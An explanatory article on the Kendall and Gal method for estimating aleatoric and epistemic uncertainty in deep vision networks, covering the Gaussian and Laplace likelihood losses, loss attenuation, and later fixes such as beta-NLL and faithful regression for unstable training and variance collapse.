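# Combining aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in one deep vision model: the Kendall and Gal method

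## The two kinds of uncertainty and the proposal to estimate both

The Kendall and Gal method makes a single computer vision network output two separate estimates of how wrong each prediction may be. One covers aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. The other covers epistemic uncertainty, which comes from doubt about whether training has found the right model. Kendall and Gal (2017) proposed the method in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* They tested it on identifying the kind of object each pixel of a photograph shows and on estimating each pixel's distance from the camera using a single image.

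Kendall and Gal were motivated by safety, since an ordinary network does not indicate how much to trust its answers. They begin with a fatal crash in May 2016, in which the perception system of a car with assisted driving mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They argue that the system might have made a better decision if it had assigned a high uncertainty to that output.

That is a reason to estimate uncertainty, but not yet a reason to estimate two kinds. If a machine must always answer immediately, the source of its error hardly matters, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) note in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that Bayesian statisticians often make this point. The source matters when there are other options, such as passing the image to a person or collecting more training images of the troublesome kind. More images reduce the model's ignorance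 but not the noise in the data. The second estimate is therefore useful only if it measures something the first does not, and whether it does is the main question about the method.

### Regression, classification and one output per pixel

A neural network computes its output from its input through layers of simple units controlled by many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a measure of the network's errors on examples with known answers. In regression, the network predicts a quantity on a continuous scale, such as a distance in metres. In classification, it picks from a fixed list of categories, such as road, car and pedestrian.

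Many vision tasks require a prediction for every pixel, which is called dense prediction. Semantic segmentation is dense classification, and monocular depth estimation is dense regression from a single photograph. For a 640 by 480 image, the model must make 307,200 predictions, and each one needs an uncertainty estimate.

A classifier first produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Entropy summarizes the probabilities in one number, the negative sum of each probability times its natural logarithm. It is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when every class has an equal share. The three probabilities above have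 an entropy of about 0.83, and the maximum for three classes is about 1.10.

A network can be uncertain about a prediction even when its softmax probability is high, as Gal and Ghahramani (2015) point out in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. They sketch a problem with two classes in which the network's fitted curve keeps rising beyond the range of the training examples. A point far outside that range gets probability 1, although many other curves would have fitted the same examples and some of them would have put the point in the other class. Gal (2016), in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, gives the example of a website that identifies dog breeds and receives a photograph of a cat. The softmax has to divide its probability among dog breeds, and it can give nearly all of it to one of them.

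### Noise in the data, doubt about the model

"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *aleator*, a dice player, and "epistemic" from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show the difference with two questions that have the same two possible answers: will this coin land heads or tails, and does the Swahili word *kichwa* mean head or tail? Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds on both. They can look up the word in a dictionary, but no amount of study will let them predict the coin toss.

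A photograph of a featureless wall is a standard example of aleatoric uncertainty in vision. A depth network estimates distance from texture and vanishing lines, and a blank wall has neither, so walls at many distances look much the same. Training on a thousand more photographs of blank walls would leave the next one just as ambiguous. Object edges are similarly ambiguous in segmentation. A pixel on the border between a car and the road may take in light from both, and annotators will not all draw the border in the same place.

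The simplest case of epistemic uncertainty is an object absent from the training set, like the cat on the dog website. Rare objects cause a milder version. One depth dataset that Kendall and Gal used consists of indoor scenes with few people, and they point to a person in a test image as a place where the epistemic estimate is high. With enough people in the training images, this uncertainty should go away.

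Aleatoric noise also comes in two forms. Homoscedastic noise has the same size for every input, like the rounding error of a digital scale, while heteroscedastic noise changes with the input. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the example of laser range-finders, whose error usually grows in proportion to distance. Images are full of heteroscedastic noise, since a blank wall and a richly textured street can appear in the same dataset or even the same frame, and a single noise level for all pixels would not fit either.

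Textbooks often call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible and epistemic uncertainty reducible. Gal avoids those words because a better instrument reduces aleatoric uncertainty too. In their conference poster, Kendall and Gal also describe aleatoric uncertainty as something that more sensor precision can explain away. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that a new input feature can do the same, since two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly when a second is added. A depth camera would remove most of the ambiguity about the blank wall. The definition therefore has to hold the sensor and the inputs fixed. Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains however many more examples of the same kind are collected.

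Epistemic uncertainty includes doubt about which weights are right for a given network design and doubt about whether that design can represent the truth at all. More data will not fix a design that cannot. Kendall and Gal define epistemic uncertainty as doubt about the weights, so their estimate does not account for a poor choice of architecture.

### A probability for the data and a probability for the weights

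Bayesian statistics represents both kinds of uncertainty with probability distributions. The likelihood is the probability that a network with particular weights assigns to the answers in the training set. For regression, the usual choice is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the network's prediction, with a variance equal to the amount of noise expected around it. If the variance is the same constant everywhere, the weights with the highest likelihood are those with the smallest sum of squared errors, so ordinary training can find them without estimating the noise.

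Maximum likelihood training finds one good set of weights and stops. A Bayesian treatment starts from a prior, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing any data, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

p(W | X, Y) = p(Y | X, W) · p(W) / p(Y | X)

Here W stands for the weights, X for the training inputs and Y for their answers. The left-hand side is the posterior over weights. It gives high probability to every set of weights that explains the data well, and many sets do when data are scarce. To predict, a Bayesian network averages the predictions of all possible sets of weights, counting each in proportion to its posterior probability.

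Suppose that only two sets of weights remain plausible. If one predicts a depth of 3 metres for a pixel and the other predicts 5, the difference is epistemic uncertainty, and more data could rule out one of them. If both predict 4 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, there is no epistemic uncertainty about that pixel's depth, and the 1 metre is aleatoric. Real networks have both kinds of uncertainty at once.

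Computing the denominator, p(Y | X), requires a sum over every possible setting of what may be millions of weights. Nobody can do this for a network of useful size, so every practical Bayesian network approximates the posterior.

### What existed before 2017

Neural networks were used to estimate noise in data before deep learning. In 1994, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, Nix and Weigend added an output unit to a small network to predict the variance of the noise at each input. Because datasets don't come with labels for noise, they trained both outputs by maximum likelihood, which uses the size of the network's errors in place of labels. This worked well on artificial data with known noise. Over 100,000 new points, the predicted error bars had a correlation of 0.548 with the actual errors, close to the true noise level's correlation of 0.584.

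Nix and Weigend's other experiment shows that this output can include more than aleatoric uncertainty. It used measurements of a laser's intensity, where the only known noise was the rounding of an 8-bit recording, about half a unit either way at every point. The predicted standard deviations still ran up to 6.92, and the excess came from places where the network fitted the curve badly. Nix and Weigend wrote that their estimate combines the noise of the system with the misfit of the model, and they used it to map where the fit was poor.

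Bishop and Qazaz, in *Regression with Input-Dependent Noise*, took a Bayesian approach to the same problem in 1996. Maximum likelihood tends to underestimate noise because the curve fits some of the random scatter, which makes the remaining errors too small. Averaging over the weights of the curve corrects for this. On a toy problem with ten data points per training set, their method's average log-likelihood per test point was −1.38, compared with −17.1 for maximum likelihood even after they excluded its worst failures. Their model thus already combined input-dependent noise with a distribution over weights, though it had only four basis functions for the curve and four for the noise.

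Dropout, a common training technique that switches off random units at each step to prevent overfitting, made distributions over weights practical for large networks. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout is equivalent to a form of approximate Bayesian inference. A user can leave dropout on after training, run the same input through the network many times, and use the spread of the outputs as a measure of model uncertainty. They tried this on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Far beyond the end of the data, the ordinary network predicted an absurd value with no indication of uncertainty. The repeated passes also gave an absurd value, but with a wide spread around it. Their formula for the total variance includes a term for noise in the data, but this term is the same for every input.

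Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla (2015), in *Bayesian SegNet*, applied the idea to segmentation. They ran a network repeatedly with dropout on and took the variance of the softmax probabilities at each pixel as model uncertainty. The maps showed high uncertainty along object boundaries and on visually ambiguous classes such as cyclists and pedestrians. Two years later, Kendall and Gal described *aleatoric* uncertainty as typical of object boundaries. The findings need not conflict, since a boundary can be both noisy and hard to learn, but a method that gives one number per pixel cannot separate the two effects.

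### The 2017 proposal and its claims

Kendall and Gal write that existing Bayesian deep learning captured either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty alone, and they propose estimating both in one network. The last part of the network splits in two, with one output predicting each pixel's value and the other, now usually called the variance head, estimating its noise variance. A loss derived from the Gaussian likelihood trains both outputs without any labels for noise. Dropout stays on at test time, and the image goes through the network many times, 50 in their experiments. The variance of the predictions across passes estimates epistemic uncertainty, the average of the predicted noise variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and their sum is the total uncertainty for that pixel. For classification, where a class label has no natural error bar, Kendall and Gal place the noise on the logits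 instead.

They make three claims for this design:

- Accuracy improves, by 1 to 3 percent over the same kind of network without uncertainty, mainly because the new loss gives less weight to noisy examples.
- The aleatoric estimate stays about constant as the training set grows, and does not rise on out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike the training data.
- The epistemic estimate falls as the training set grows, and rises on out-of-distribution images.

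The accuracy claim can be true even if the others are false, since a variance head might help training by reducing the influence of bad labels even if its output measured noise poorly. The claims about data size and unfamiliar images bear on whether the two numbers measure different things, and they are less certain than they seem. By definition, more examples of the same kind cannot reduce true aleatoric uncertainty. But the output of a variance head is a learned function, fitted to the same limited data as the prediction, and on an image unlike any in the training set its value is an extrapolation. The definition does not guarantee that this value stays steady, and the laser experiment had already produced a variance output that responded mostly to misfit.

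Kendall and Gal recommend modeling aleatoric uncertainty for large datasets, where they expect epistemic uncertainty to have mostly disappeared, and for real-time systems, because it needs only one pass through the network. They recommend modeling epistemic uncertainty for small datasets and for safety-critical uses, because aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify examples from outside the training data. Both recommendations apply to a driving system that has to run in real time and also notice things it has never seen before, but Kendall and Gal left a fast epistemic estimate to future research.

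## The variance output and the loss that trains it

For a depth network to predict noise as well as distance, its last layer has to output two numbers per pixel instead of one, and a new loss has to train both. The same design works for tasks with a single answer per image, where the network outputs one pair.

### One network with two outputs

A shared stack of layers, usually called the trunk, converts the image into features, which are numbers describing the texture, edges and surroundings at each location. Two small output layers use these features. One computes ŷ, the predicted depth of a pixel, and the other, called the variance head, computes σ², the variance of the noise around that depth.

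A separate network for the variance would also work, but it would be wasteful. The early layers of an image network usually learn to detect edges, and a second network would probably have to learn much the same detectors again, as Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022) point out in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*. Kendall and Gal describe the computation that the variance head adds to a shared trunk as negligible, and they needed 150 milliseconds to process a 640 by 480 image on one graphics card. Sharing does tie the two outputs together, because training adjusts the trunk to suit both the variance and the depth.

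### Deriving the loss from a bell curve

The derivation starts from an assumption about how errors arise. The recorded depth yᵢ of pixel i equals the network's prediction ŷᵢ plus random noise, and this noise follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σᵢ². Given the image x, the probability density of the recorded depth is then

p(yᵢ | x) = 1/√(2πσᵢ²) · exp(−(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²))

The density is highest when the recorded depth equals the prediction. It falls on both sides, steeply if the variance is small and gently if it is large.

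Maximum likelihood training looks for the weights that make all the recorded depths together as probable as possible. If the errors of different pixels are independent, the density for a whole image is the product of the densities for its pixels. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum and the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Each pixel contributes

−log p(yᵢ | x) = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²) + ½ log σᵢ² + ½ log 2π

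The last part is a constant, about 0.92, so training can ignore it. Writing rᵢ = yᵢ − ŷᵢ for the residual, the gap between the recorded and the predicted depth, and averaging over the D pixels of the image gives the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, or NLL:

L = (1/D) Σᵢ [ rᵢ² / (2σᵢ²) + ½ log σᵢ² ]

Nix and Weigend used this loss in 1994. Kendall and Gal add weight decay, a small penalty on large weights. Some authors, including Valdenegro-Toro, leave out the factors of one half, which doubles the loss but does not change where its minimum is. If the variance is 1 for every pixel, the log term is zero and the loss is half the squared error.

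The error term, r²/(2σ²), pulls the prediction toward the recorded depth and shrinks as the variance grows. With this term alone, a network could bring the loss close to zero by predicting an enormous variance everywhere, without learning anything about depth. The log term, ½ log σ², prevents this because it rises with the variance. A tiny variance is also penalized wherever the prediction is off, because it makes the error term very large.

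The log term in the loss comes from the factor in front of the exponential. The area under a bell curve must equal one, so a wider curve is lower. With a standard deviation of 1 the peak density is about 0.40, and with a standard deviation of 4 it is about 0.10. A network that predicts large noise everywhere therefore gives a low density to every recorded depth, including those it predicted well. The log term can also make the loss negative, which does not indicate a bug. For example, a perfect prediction with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a loss of about −2.3.

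### How the network learns noise without noise labels

To see how the loss makes up for the missing noise labels, take a single pixel, hold its residual r fixed and write v for its variance. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026), a paper on regression with unevenly distributed data, gives the slope of the loss with respect to v:

∂L/∂v = (v − r²) / (2v²)

The slope is negative when v is below r², so training raises the variance, and positive when v is above r², so training lowers it. The loss is smallest at v = r², so the network's own squared error takes the place of the noise label.

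Putting v = r² back into the loss leaves ½ + log |r|, which grows far more slowly than squared error. A residual of 1 gives a loss of 0.5 under both this and half the squared error, but a residual of 10 gives 2.8 instead of 50, and a residual of 100 gives 5.1 instead of 5,000. The NLL therefore largely prevents a few wildly wrong depth readings from outweighing thousands of good ones, as they can under squared error.

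One residual is poor evidence of noise, because a prediction on a very noisy pixel can be nearly right by luck. The method still works because the variance head computes each pixel's variance from the features, so pixels with similar features get similar variances. Suppose four such pixels have residuals of 1, −1, 3 and −3 and must share one variance. The shared value that minimizes the loss is the average of the squared residuals, which is 5. Over a large training set, the variance head learns roughly the average squared error for each kind of pixel.

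This also limits the resistance to outliers. The full logarithmic discount requires a high predicted variance at the outlier, so the image must contain some sign that the label there is unreliable. Depth sensors often fail on glass and mirrors, which a network can learn to recognise. But a patch of floor with a random error in its recorded depth looks like any other patch of floor, so the predicted variance there stays near the usual value for floors unless the network has memorised that image.

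### Why the network predicts a logarithm

The formulas above contain σ², but in practice the variance head outputs s = log σ². The loss for one pixel becomes

L = ½ exp(−s) · r² + ½ s

Kendall and Gal give two reasons for the change. The loss no longer divides by a number that could be zero, and the head can output any real number and still describe a valid variance. An output of 0 means a variance of 1, 1.39 means about 4, and −4.6 means about 0.01. Some networks instead keep the variance positive with softplus, a smooth function that turns any number into a positive one.

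The logarithm also reduces the slope that trains the variance head when the variance is small. The slope with respect to s is ½(1 − r²/σ²). For a residual of 2 and a variance of 0.01, this is −199.5, whereas the slope with respect to the variance itself is −19,950. Log-variance outputs are still in use nine years later, well outside computer vision. *Heteroscedastic Neural Surrogate Modeling for Robust and Rapid Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes a network for fusion plasma diagnostics that predicts a separate log variance for every channel of a spectrum, also for numerical stability.

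### Loss attenuation

Training moves each output against the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that output, and a larger gradient means a larger step. For the prediction, the gradient is

∂L/∂ŷ = (ŷ − y) / σ²

With squared error alone it would be ŷ − y. The NLL divides the same error by the variance, so a pixel with a high predicted variance has less influence on what the network learns about depth. Kendall and Gal call this effect learned loss attenuation. For a pixel with a residual of 2, the numbers are:

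| Variance | Error term | Log term | Loss | Size of the gradient for the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.00 | −0.69 | 7.31 | 8 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.19 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 1.39 | 1.51 | 0.125 |

The loss is lowest at a variance of 4, the square of the residual. Raising the variance from 1 to 4 cuts the loss from 2.0 to 1.19 and the gradient from 2 to 0.5. At a variance of 16, the error adds little to the loss, but the log term is large enough to make the total higher than at 4.

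Older robust losses also reduce the influence of large errors, but they apply a fixed rule based on the size of the residual. Here the reduction also depends on the image, through the predicted variance. Suppose the predicted depth is wrong by 2 metres at two pixels, one on a well-textured car door with a variance of 0.25 and the other on a blank wall with a variance of 4. The gradient with respect to the predicted depth is then sixteen times as large for the car door. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* that the prediction learns as it would under squared error if each training point were sampled with probability proportional to one over its variance.

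Learning the variance shrinks the gradient for large residuals and enlarges it for small ones. Englesson, Mehrpanah and Azizpour (2023) show in *Logistic-Normal Likelihoods for Heteroscedastic Label Noise* that when the variance is at its best value for a residual r, which is r², the gradient for the prediction has size 1/|r|. A residual of 10 then produces a gradient of 0.1, and a residual of 0.1 produces a gradient of 10, whereas the gradient of squared error grows with the residual. A floor under the variance limits the increase for small residuals. If the variance cannot fall below 1, a residual of 0.5 gives a gradient of 0.5, the same as squared error, instead of the gradient of 2 it would give at its best variance of 0.25. Attenuation then starts only with residuals larger than 1.

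The effect on accuracy can be modest. In *HHP-Net*, Cantarini, Figari Tomenotti and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to estimate the direction of a person's head from the positions of the eyes, ears and nose. It outputs three angles and a log variance for each. Compared with plain squared error, this loss reduced the average error in all four combinations of training and test data they tried, from 3.70 to 3.68 degrees, from 5.28 to 5.18, from 6.26 to 6.16 and from 8.07 to 7.70. The largest of these reductions is under 5 percent. The predicted variances were lowest when all five facial points were available and rose when Cantarini and colleagues removed some of them. An aleatoric estimate should behave this way, because missing points leave less information in the input.

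### The Laplace version

Kendall and Gal derive their loss from a Gaussian but ran their depth experiments with a Laplace distribution, because they typically found that absolute error works better than squared error for regression in vision. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak than the Gaussian and heavier tails, so it treats large errors as less surprising. Its density is

p(y | x) = 1/(2b) · exp(−|y − ŷ| / b)

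where b, the scale, sets the width. Taking the negative logarithm and dropping the constant log 2 gives

L = |r|/b + log b

As before, the loss has an error term that shrinks as b grows and a log term that rises. Its slope with respect to b is (b − |r|)/b², so for a fixed residual the best scale is b = |r|, and the loss there is 1 + log |r|. For a residual of 2, the loss is 2.0 at b = 1, about 1.69 at b = 2 and about 1.89 at b = 4. When pixels share a scale, training moves it toward their average absolute error. Training also moves the prediction toward the median of the plausible depths, whereas the Gaussian loss moves it toward the mean.

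The gradient with respect to the prediction has size 1/b regardless of the residual's size, so a large error has no more influence than a small one even before the learned scale attenuates it. At the best scale, b = |r|, the gradient has size 1/|r|, as in the Gaussian case.

The Laplace loss has become common in tasks that match pixels between two images. *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (Ilg, Çiçek and colleagues, 2018) used it to predict optical flow, the movement of each pixel from one video frame to the next. *FAST* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still uses it for a model trained on 6 million image pairs. *CroCo v2* (2022) reports that the Laplace loss beat plain absolute error on every stereo and optical flow benchmark in the paper. Some of that gain may come from better merging of image tiles rather than from attenuation, because the CroCo model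 processes large images in overlapping tiles and merges them using the predicted scale, which a network trained with plain absolute error does not have.

### Two mistakes that the Laplace version invites

The Kendall and Gal method adds aleatoric variance to epistemic variance, so the Laplace scale b must first be converted to a variance, 2b². If depth is in metres, b is also in metres but the variance is in square metres, so adding b directly mixes units. Using b as the variance overstates it fivefold when b is 0.1 metres (the true variance is 0.02 square metres) and understates it fourfold when b is 2 metres (the true variance is 8 square metres). If the network outputs s = log b, the variance is 2·exp(2s), not exp(s).

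Published notation makes it easy to mistake the Laplace scale for a standard deviation or a variance. *Learning the Distribution of Errors in Stereo Matching* (2023) writes the scale as σ, the usual symbol for a standard deviation. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) uses V for the variance in its Gaussian loss and for the scale in its Laplace loss. Kendall and Gal give the loss with the predicted variance and the formula for total variance only in Gaussian form, so anyone who reimplements their depth experiments has to work out the conversion from Laplace scale to variance. Ilg and colleagues state that the variance is 2b² and use it as their uncertainty estimate.

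The other mistake is in the wording. Kendall and Gal say they derive the loss "using a Laplacian prior". A prior is a distribution over the weights, but the Laplace distribution here describes how recorded depths scatter around the prediction, which makes it a likelihood. *Concrete Dropout* (2017), a paper on dropout rates, uses the clearer term "Laplace noise". A Laplace prior on the weights would add a penalty on their absolute size and push many of them to zero, but it would not change how the loss treats residuals.

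### What the loss takes for granted

Adding up the losses of separate pixels assumes that their errors are independent, but depth errors are often correlated. If a network misjudges the distance of a wall, it tends to misjudge all of it in the same direction. Suppose the wall covers 10,000 pixels, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the errors were independent, the wall's average depth would be accurate to about 1 centimetre, but if every pixel had the same error, the average would be as uncertain as any single pixel. The predicted variances are the same in both cases, so they describe the uncertainty of one pixel but not of an object or a surface. Describing that would require a covariance for every pair of pixels, or about 94 billion entries for a 640 by 480 image. Ilg and colleagues make a similar simplification within each pixel by treating horizontal and vertical motion as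 independent, which they describe as an approximation.

Both distributions also have one symmetric peak. At the edge of a chair, a pixel may belong to the chair at 2 metres or to the wall behind it at 10 metres. If the two are equally likely, the Gaussian loss is lowest at a predicted depth of 6 metres with a standard deviation of 4, although neither surface is at that depth. The large variance is a useful warning that the prediction is uncertain, but it doesn't show that there are two likely depths. Ilg and colleagues handled such cases with a network that makes several predictions. During training, the loss applies only to the best prediction, so the others can cover different possibilities. A second network then merges them into one prediction and one uncertainty.

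Separating the two uncertainties depends most on the assumption that the prediction is already good. The variance head learns the average squared error, which is the noise variance plus the square of the prediction's own mistake. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres (a variance of 0.25), but the network predicts depths 1 metre too large for some kind of surface, the best variance output there is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, five times the true noise variance. Stirn and colleagues describe the same behaviour, where a model assigns a high variance to a poor prediction whatever the real noise is. If more training images would correct the 1-metre mistake, most of that 1.25 is epistemic uncertainty labelled as aleatoric. Overfitting instead makes the variance output too small, as Bishop and Qazaz had already shown for maximum likelihood. Outside the range of the training data there are no residuals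 to learn from, and Valdenegro-Toro considers the variance output invalid there.

Attenuation can also make a bad prediction persist. With the true noise variance of 0.25, the 1-metre mistake would produce a gradient of 4, and training would correct it quickly. With the inflated variance of 1.25, the gradient is only 0.8, so the network improves most slowly on the surfaces it predicts worst.

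## Why the variance output is hard to train, and the changed losses

On some problems, the loss attenuates badly predicted points so much that training almost stops while the predictions are still badly wrong. A large network can instead memorise its training targets, and its predicted variance then falls to nearly zero. Researchers have proposed modified losses and training schemes for both failures, but several that fix the first do nothing about the second.

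### A curve that the network fails to fit

Seitzer and colleagues showed the first failure on a problem that should be easy. The data were 1,000 evenly spaced points from a sine wave with twelve cycles and an amplitude of 0.4, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. With squared error, a network with two hidden layers of 128 units reached the best possible root mean squared error (RMSE), 0.01, within 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian NLL, the RMSE was still above 0.1 after 10 million updates. Other random seeds and optimizer settings gave similar results.

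The NLL has its minimum at the true curve, so the problem is the path training takes to reach it. At first the network finds roughly the best straight line through the wave and raises the variance to match the remaining error. Errors above and below the line cancel, so the line stays straight until small chance asymmetries in the data break the balance. The network then begins to fit a few cycles at the left end, where its residuals shrink toward 0.01 and its predicted variance toward 0.0001. In the cycles it has not learned, the variance stays near 0.08, the average squared height of the wave.

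The gradients are then larger where the fit is already good. At an unlearned crest, the prediction is off by 0.4, and dividing by the variance of 0.08 gives a gradient of 5. In the fitted part, an error of 0.01 divided by a variance of 0.0001 gives a gradient of 100. Under squared error, the crest's gradient would have been 40 times that of the fitted part. So a badly fitted region gets a high variance, the high variance shrinks its gradient, and the small gradient keeps it badly fitted. Late in training, each unlearned point had about as much influence as if it had been sampled with probability 1 in 100,000 under squared error, compared with 1 in 1,000 under uniform sampling.

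Kendall and Gal describe the same weighting as an advantage because it reduces the influence of unreliable labels, but it also reduces the influence of pixels that the network has not yet learned to fit. Suppose a depth network has a large residual on a mirror, where the sensor failed, and another on a thin chair leg that it has not yet learned to outline. The variance head raises the variance for both, so training gives both less weight, which is useful for the mirror but harmful for the chair leg. Seitzer and colleagues observed the harmful effect in a simulated task in which an agent slides an object along a line. The NLL network assigned high variance to a fraction of the data, which then had little influence on training, even though it contained the physical interactions that mattered most for the task.

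### Beta-NLL

Their repair multiplies the loss for each point by a power of its predicted variance:

L = ⌊σ^(2β)⌋ · [ r² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ² ]

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mark a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat the enclosed value as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient for the prediction becomes

∂L/∂ŷ = (ŷ − y) / σ^(2−2β)

With β = 0 this is the ordinary NLL. With β = 1 the variance cancels in the prediction's gradient, leaving the gradient of squared error. The recommended value, 0.5, divides the error by the standard deviation instead of the variance. In the sine example, the gradient is then about 1.4 at the unlearned crest and 1 for the small error in the fitted part, so training no longer neglects the crest.

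The stop-gradient is essential. Without it, the loss for β = 1 would be ½r² + ½σ² log σ², which is lowest at a variance of about 0.37 regardless of the residual, so the variance head would learn nothing about noise. With it, the gradient with respect to the variance is still zero at σ² = r², as under the NLL, and only the step size changes.

Beta-NLL takes one extra line of code and adds no noticeable computation. It also adds a setting, β, to choose, and the loss value no longer indicates model quality, so Seitzer and colleagues advise monitoring training with the original NLL. On the sine wave, β = 0.5 worked across a wide range of network sizes and learning rates. On the sliding-object task, it reduced the RMSE from 0.0192 to 0.0064, slightly below the 0.0068 obtained with squared error. For a simulated robot arm that lifts objects, the RMSE fell from 0.00163 to 0.00096.

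Results on small tabular datasets were less uniform. Training with β = 0.5 gave an RMSE statistically indistinguishable from the best method's on seven of twelve standard regression datasets, compared with five for the NLL and all twelve for squared error. On the smallest dataset, 308 measurements of yacht hulls, β = 0.5 had an RMSE of 2.35, worse than the NLL's 1.22.

The test closest to the Kendall and Gal method used NYUv2, a set of indoor photographs with measured depths. Seitzer and colleagues took an existing depth network, removed its final Transformer module and made its last layer output a depth and a variance for each pixel. The last column gives the average log-likelihood, which is higher when the predicted depths and variances make the measured depths more probable.

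| Loss | RMSE (metres) | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| NLL (β = 0) | 0.3854 | −4.52 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.3818 | −8.15 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.3789 | −7.50 |
| β = 0.75 | 0.3800 | −7.35 |
| β = 1 | 0.3845 | −5.10 |
| Squared error | 0.3776 | none |

Switching from the NLL to β = 0.5 lowers the error by 1.7 percent, and the depth maps look sharper. This gain is small compared with the tenfold gap on the sine wave, and without a spread across repeated runs it is hard to know how much of it is chance. The log-likelihood gets worse at every positive β, so the more accurate depths have variances that fit their errors less well.

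Even the NLL's score of −4.52 is poor. If this is a per-pixel average, as its size suggests, a single well-chosen variance for all pixels would have scored around −0.5. The predicted variances on test images were therefore probably far too small in many places. This is the second failure, and beta-NLL does not address it.

### Shielding the prediction from the variance

Even with β = 1, the variance head still affects the predicted depth through the shared trunk. Stirn and colleagues remove this influence too. They call a model with a variance output "faithful" if its predictions are as accurate as those of the same network without that output. To guarantee this, they multiply the gradient for the prediction by the variance, which leaves the plain squared-error gradient, and they stop the gradient from the variance head before it reaches the trunk. In one formula, the loss is

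L = ½r² + ⌊r²⌋ / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

where the variance head computes σ² from trunk features that also sit behind a stop-gradient. The first term trains the trunk and the prediction, and the other two train only the variance head. Given the same random seed, every update to the trunk and the prediction matches that of a network trained on squared error alone.

A small experiment with 500 points shows how the losses differ. Nearly all the points lie in the middle of the range, with one isolated point at each end. The NLL network quickly fitted the middle points, made a large error at the right-hand isolated point, and raised the variance there until that point had no effect on training. Beta-NLL with β = 0.5 reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. Beta-NLL with β = 1 and the faithful loss both fitted the isolated points.

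With the targets scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the faithful loss had the best or tied-best RMSE on all eleven regression datasets. Setting β = 0.5 did so on seven and the NLL on one. One of the widest gaps was on a dataset about the wear of naval engines, where the RMSE was 0.0247 for the faithful loss, 0.159 for β = 0.5 and 0.533 for the NLL.

Stirn and colleagues count the faithful loss as best or tied for likelihood on all eleven datasets, but they compare likelihoods only among methods whose predictions pass an accuracy test against the squared-error network. The faithful loss therefore counts as best or tied on the Boston house-price data, even though its predicted variances did far worse there than a constant variance of 1. Its average log-likelihood was −17.4, compared with −2.04 for the NLL and −0.965 for the squared-error network with the constant variance. A value this low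 arises when some held-out points have errors much larger than the predicted variance allows.

The guarantee also means that the predictions can never be better than those of squared error, so the faithful loss gives up the accuracy gain that Kendall and Gal expected from attenuation. Other losses beat squared error in at least some cases. On one dataset of how well the gene-silencing system Cas13 works on different target sequences, β = 0.5 gave an RMSE of 0.272, against 0.279 for both squared error and the faithful loss.

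Stirn and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on whether a variance output measures noise. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it, on images of handwritten digits with no added noise. The predicted variance was still high along the edges of the digits, where the compression lost detail. They class all of this variance as epistemic, because only a different model could reduce it. They then added noise to each image inside a rectangular patch, tilted at an angle that depended on the digit, and trained a second network on the noisy copies. The second network's variance showed both the edges and the patch. Subtracting the first network's variance left a good picture of the patch alone.

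The variance output can recover the true noise when a clean copy of the data exists for comparison. Biologists sometimes have something close to a clean copy because they can average repeated measurements of the same experiment. Depth estimation would need a second, much more accurate depth measurement of the same scenes, which photograph collections rarely include.

### Changing what the two outputs mean

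Another fix for the first failure keeps the Gaussian likelihood but changes what the network outputs. In the natural parametrisation, the two outputs are η₁ = ŷ/σ², the prediction divided by the variance, and η₂ = −1/(2σ²). The gradient of the NLL with respect to η₁ is ŷ − y, which is not divided by the variance, so a high variance no longer shrinks the gradient for that output. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) uses this form in its experiments because joint training of the usual two outputs is known to be unstable.

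*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a paper on neural networks for particle physics, compared the natural form with the ordinary NLL and with squared error. The ordinary NLL was more accurate than squared error despite its instability. The natural form could lose accuracy when the data had no noise, and the paper suggests that it may help only when the noise varies a lot across the training set.

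### Variance collapse

The second failure begins when the network fits its training targets too closely, including their noise. The best variance for a residual r is r², so it goes to zero as the residuals do. When r = 0, only the log term of the loss remains, and it falls without limit as the variance shrinks. Its slope with respect to the variance is 1/(2σ²), so the collapse accelerates as the variance falls. If the network outputs the log variance instead, the slope is a constant ½ and the output decreases steadily.

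The network still makes errors on new images. If it predicts a variance of 0.0001 for a pixel and the depth is wrong by half a metre, the error term of the loss is 1,250. A minimum variance prevents numerical breakdown but not overconfidence. Seitzer and colleagues add 0.00000001 to the variance in most of their experiments, which still allows a standard deviation as low as 0.0001.

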